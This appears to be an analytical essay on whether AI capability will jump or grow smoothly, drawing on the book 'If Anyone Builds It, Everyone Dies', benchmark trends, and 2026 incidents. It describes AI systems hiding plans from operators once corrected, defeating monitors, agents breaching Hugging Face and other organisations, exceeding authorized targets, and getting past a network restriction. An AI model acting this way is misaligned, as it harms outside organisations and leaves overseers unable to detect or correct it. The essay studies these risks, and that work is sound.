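Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In a story in the book, a developer leaves an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours. Sable starts to reason in a new way, its safeguards stop working, and it eventually takes over.

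In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier objected that the conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a sudden jump in capability that the book hardly defends. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only "one shot at the real test". Collier replied that if progress is continuous, even if it is fast, people will get more than one shot. She added that Yudkowsky had once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but it has spent years there. According to Collier, Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

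Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He said Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote a story in which the AI can't improve itself much until after it has defeated humanity. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Earlier space missions teach us a lot about how to deflect it, but we still get only one attempt. Similarly, work on weaker AI is useful, but nobody can practise on a system able to take over the world, because we couldn't recover from a failure.

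In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her claim that everything in the book rests on an intelligence explosion. She still objected that the book's argument needs some radical discontinuity between the first dangerous system and those before it. Otherwise, she asked, why would the failures of earlier systems teach us nothing useful about controlling Sable, the AI in the book's story? Another commenter answered that Sable differs from its predecessors only in degree, and that the technical advances in the story resemble those between real generations of models. A third thought the story did contain a jump that broke the oversight tools but didn't need one, because an update could change how a system reasons enough to defeat its monitors without making it more capable.

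The first Moon landing is a useful comparison for both sides. It had to work at the first attempt, or two people would probably have died. But two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown the same type of landing craft to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and come back. People can therefore rehearse nearly all of a project that has only one real test. The Apollo 10 rehearsal was informative because nothing about the Moon changes in the last 15 kilometres. Harms suspects that AI may behave differently once it is able to take over, since a weaker system has little reason to plan for it, and the first dangerous system might also be the first to scheme seriously. He calls this uncertain and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

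The philosopher William MacAskill took a position between these two. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is a nickname for the intelligence explosion) quotes his review, in which he wrote that "sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely", though AI might go from automating its own research to superintelligence in months or years. In the comments under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his best guess was that AI would make three to five years' progress in one year once it fully automates that research, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent probability to much larger accelerations. If the bakery's system now gains 5 points a week, his best guess would raise that to 15 to 25 points a week. Over ten weeks it would gain 150 to 250 points, a range that includes the invented margin of 200. Someone can therefore reject jumps and still not know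 whether people would respond in time.

MacAskill also asked how anyone who calls present safety work insufficient, but not irrelevant, can be so sure it will stay insufficient. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made a related criticism in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He was sympathetic to the claim that building superintelligence with today's techniques would kill everyone, but objected when Yudkowsky and Soares made the claim without limiting it to today's techniques.

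Harms is right that slow growth can end in disaster without a jump, if failures stay hidden or corrections stop working on stronger systems. But Collier is right that to conclude that everyone will die, and not merely that everyone might, someone has to show that a jump, hidden failures or failed corrections will happen. A large enough jump would make the stronger conclusion nearly certain. Without one, the pessimists have to defend a claim about which lessons carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones. The book's examples of past failures make that claim plausible but not certain.

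### Slow growth with hidden failures

Suppose the bakery's system gains one point a week, so that r × t is only 10. The owner tracks misleading reports and asks the supplier to correct each one. She finds 12 in the first year, five in the second and none in the third. The corrections may have made the system honest, or they may have taught it to avoid the kinds of misleading report she can detect.

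Yudkowsky described a more extreme version in 2021, in which a system at first plots openly against its operators because it hasn't yet worked out that they will react. Once it understands them better, it hides its plans, and the operators conclude that their latest correction worked. The system's capability rises smoothly, but its visible failures disappear just as it becomes more dangerous.

For a failure that nobody notices, t has no limit, so the condition r × t < m fails at any rate of growth above zero. Slow growth can still help the owner if she uses the time to check for failures. She can put a separate thermometer in the cold room, or hire the food inspector to compare a sample of reports with what actually happened. If she only waits for problems to become obvious, growth spread over three years may leave her no safer than the same growth in three weeks.

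### A jump within firm limits

Suppose the supplier replaces the system overnight with one that is 1,000 points better at planning. The new system can set the oven timers within fixed hours and adjust the cold room, where the mechanical stop still keeps the temperature from rising above 5 degrees. It has no email, no money and no connection to other machines. She has had no time to learn how it fails, and P5 doesn't help her. But the worst plan she could approve would waste some bread and a month's electricity.

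Something like this happened in chess, when AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training. The jump did no harm because the system could only choose moves.

The limits must not depend on the system's weakness. The metal stop meets this condition, and so does the guarantee for a quantilizer, which holds however cleverly the system ranks plans. A password that stopped the old system may not stop the new one, and a limit that tightens after each failure won't yet have been adjusted for the new system's failures. The owner can also still do harm by carrying out the system's advice herself.

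### The premises at risk

| Change | Premises most at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | P2 and P5, and also P1 and P3 where software enforces them | The owner has to judge unfamiliar plans, and the system may be able to defeat controls that held its predecessor |
| Fast continuous growth | P4 and P5 | New versions arrive before people have corrected the old ones, and every pause costs more |
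| Threshold in behaviour | P1, P2 and P5 | After a clean record, the system begins to evade a control or mislead the owner |

Gradual progress may threaten P4, the premise that people keep the safeguards, more than a sudden jump would. If a bakery owner's AI system becomes strikingly different overnight, she will probably read its first plans carefully. If it improves a little every week and almost never makes a visible mistake, no single change prompts her to become careful again. Slow improvement gives her more time to notice failures, but also more time to get used to pressing "Always allow".

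## What the record shows about capability jumps

P5, the premise that failures first appear early and in a form that can be corrected, is easier to defend if AI has improved in small steps so far. Other technologies give a rough idea of how common large jumps are.

### Jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years it puts a record ahead of its previous trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, which puts the record 95 years ahead. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

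The group examined 38 trends in about 21 fields, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of them. Nuclear weapons, for example, were equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight.

Twelve out of 38 trends is probably well above the normal rate, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even in these trends, only 1.4 per cent of new data points were large, robust jumps. Neither of the AI trends had a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, though the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare AlexNet with.

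Whether a jump occurred can depend on what you measure and how you extrapolate from past data. Nuclear weapons did not clearly increase explosive energy per dollar. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if you assume ship sizes grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if you fit a curve that bends upwards more sharply.

These results are also less reassuring for a technology that moves quickly, because AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. The best AI models have recently gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's general index, so three years of progress overnight would be a jump of 42 points. AI Impacts would not have counted that jump, even though it is larger than the 36-point gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

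### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described dozens of "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones have. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the earlier scores, which counts against P5.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring method produced most of these apparent jumps. Suppose a correct answer has L digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If it earns a point only when every digit is right, then

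chance of earning the point = p^L

If a model gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 3 per cent chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right. That chance rises to 33 per cent when the accuracy per digit is 80 per cent, and to 77 per cent when it is 95 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the improvement looked smooth.

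Later work still found some evidence of emergence. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The scoring method explains much of the suddenness, but perhaps not all of it.

For a user, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Suppose a system must get 20 steps right to break out of a restricted network. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds in about 1 per cent of attempts. That rises to about 12 per cent if it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and to about 82 per cent if it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. Someone who counts only successful breakouts sees almost none for a long time and then a rapid rise, but a developer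 who tests the separate steps can anticipate the rise. So the mirage argument supports P5 only if somebody measures the steps, and a bakery owner can't do that herself.

### A steady index and a sudden score

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to earlier results and compares how well each predicts later ones. There is strong evidence on three of its four measures of capability that progress has sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines described those three measures best overall, with one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for other models. Several other curves also fitted well, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain.

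On Epoch's general index, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best of the other models had gained 6 a year. When reasoning models arrived, their trend line started about 4.7 points above the other one, a lead of roughly nine months at the old rate. Their faster growth has mattered more than that initial jump, adding another 16 points to the lead over two years. From o1 in December 2024 until the end of August 2026, no new record on the index beat the previous one by more than about 3.2 points.

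The scores on ARC-AGI-3 look completely different. This benchmark, run by the ARC Prize foundation, consists of simple games without instructions, and a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) give scores for models in between.

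| Model | Release in 2026 | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | 62.7% |

Astra's index score was consistent with Epoch AI's trend line, which predicted 165.3 for that week, with a 90 per cent interval from 162.0 to 170.8.

Both records can be right because a single test is informative only over a limited range of ability. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI uses the formula

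chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take invented values of 0.5 for a and 165 for b. A model with an ability of 155 answers correctly 0.7 per cent of the time, one at 160 does so 8 per cent of the time, and one at 165 does so half the time. At 14 points a year, models go from 155 to 165 in under nine months. The score on a test made up of such questions would shoot up even though ability grew at a constant rate. An index that combines easy and hard tests rises more evenly, because some of them are always in the steep part of the curve.

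This can't be the whole explanation. Sol and Opus 5 are half a point apart on the index and have almost the same 90 per cent intervals, yet Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize, which designed the test, called Astra a "step-function change" in the abilities of leading models, though it added that games with fixed rules and goals don't represent the complexity of the real world. It had wrongly expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to complete the games. In a run with more favourable settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 per cent of levels.

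### Abilities that a test had missed

Some of the rise also came from how people ran the models. In July OpenAI found that the standard software for ARC-AGI-3 discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the game record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old moves instead, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize later saw a similar effect with Astra, whose best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when it could use the memory features OpenAI had designed for it.

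Capability can therefore jump without a new model. The bakery's supplier could change a memory setting overnight, and a system that used to lose track of long plans might start to carry them out well. An owner who goes back to careful reading only when the supplier announces a new version would miss the jump.

If a user relies on warning signs in one domain, she needs to know how fast the system is improving in that domain. The broad index is a poor substitute. Sol did not compromise AISI's hardened company network in any run, and Astra compromised it in every run it completed, although the two models are only about six points apart on the index. Six points is about five months of progress at the recent rate. From that, she can estimate how often to expect large changes in particular skills, but not which skills will change.

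The speed-up may also be uneven across skills, which would affect the premises differently. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones in training. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though there was little early data. Faster progress in areas where answers are easy to check threatens P2 less, because the user can check them too. But it threatens P1 more, because a system needs programming skill to defeat software controls.

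### When the measurement runs out

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's capability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI found that growth in this measure sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. In its own index, it found an earlier and larger acceleration of 90 per cent.

In 2026 models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what it can measure. Anthropic estimates that the horizon doubles about every four months. If so, 16 hours would become 128 hours within a year. But METR's tasks would give much the same result for a model with a horizon of 20 hours as for one with a horizon of 128. So if these figures don't show a jump, that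 isn't evidence that growth is still smooth.

AISI reported in May 2026 that two of that year's models had exceeded its earlier trend for cyber tasks. Two results are too few to show whether this skill is now growing permanently faster or jumped once. Either would be a problem for a user who had extrapolated the old trend to decide how often to replace her passwords and locks.

Better tests would help more here than slower progress would. A developer can write harder tasks, or record how far a model gets before it fails. But both take time, and the developer has to finish them before the model they are meant to test arrives.

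### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth could also accelerate because AI does more of the research. Anthropic says Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's risk report that August said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

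All of these figures come from a company reporting on itself. The figures are compatible with each other because an engineer can write code much faster and still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an earlier Anthropic report, warns that staff surveys about such gains are hard to calibrate. It also objects that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

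Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

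Each factor is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The return to research, for example, is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's index to estimate the effect of algorithms on capability, and get about 6.5 on their scale. At that value, algorithms that need a tenth of the computing power would add about 15 points to the index.

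They conclude that the feedback would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9 per cent since coding agents came into use, based partly on what engineers report about their own work. By this estimate, the feedback doesn't yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

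A user can be in trouble well before feedback is strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6, which plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's formula. If the factors stay constant, the paper's equations imply that feedback eventually multiplies the growth in algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. If the 9 per cent rose to 12, k would be 0.8, still below the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the multiplier would be 5. Growth would then eventually be twice as fast, and people would have half as long to correct a fault.

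This calculation is at least as uncertain as the 9 per cent figure it uses. In surveys, technical workers put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. The feedback could also weaken if experiments need more computing power than companies can buy, or if models remain poor at choosing which ideas to test. Cunningham and colleagues add that the acceleration might be confined to narrow skills, such as making AI training more efficient, while broader abilities lag. The index might then not show much of the acceleration, just as it did not show the difference between Sol and Opus 5.

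Faster research would also affect the people who oversee it. Chan and colleagues point out that a single decision to develop the next model might then produce a much larger jump than it does today, and that people under time pressure make careless decisions. They also suspect that safety research is harder to speed up than capability research, because safety progress is harder to measure. However, AI tools can help people find and correct faults. If a correction that took ten weeks takes five, people can keep up with growth twice as fast.

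### Whether people acted on the warnings

The failures of 2026 were serious enough that two leading developers stopped some of their work in response. From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

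Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. A month later it said it had halted external security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Supporters of P5 can fairly cite these cases, because the failures did limited damage, people traced them, and companies paused some of their work despite strong commercial reasons to continue. But Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and the public heard of Anthropic's earliest breaches more than three months after they happened. Failures that harm outsiders are also relatively easy to notice because the outsiders complain, whereas no outsider would complain about a misleading report to the bakery owner.

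Whether the response was fast enough depends on how growth is measured. OpenAI resumed its largest run about seven weeks after the attack began. At 14 points a year, the index rises by about two points in that time, which suggests that systems would still be much the same when a correction arrived. But in the eight weeks between the releases of Sol and Astra, OpenAI's best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, so a correction designed for Sol had to work on a model with quite different abilities.

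The correction seemed to work on OpenAI's own test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when it faces a difficult or impossible task. Sol, run without the released product's safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra did so in none. But in AISI's simulations, Astra completed attacks on out-of-scope targets more than four times as often as Sol did. The tests differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a fault can disappear on the test developers built to detect it while a similar fault becomes more common elsewhere. The owner who found no misleading reports in the third year likewise couldn't rule out a similar fault elsewhere.

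By 25 September, OpenAI was pausing again, after an agent in training had got past a network restriction. This time it said it would stop all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. Cutting the systems off from the internet, as OpenAI did before it resumed training, is more likely to keep working after the next jump in capability than changing how the model tends to behave. But a system that has to deal with suppliers and customers needs a connection once people start to use it.

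OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and resume training. No outside body had to confirm that they had corrected the faults first. A pause gives people time to correct faults, but the bakery owner has only the developer's word that they used the time well.
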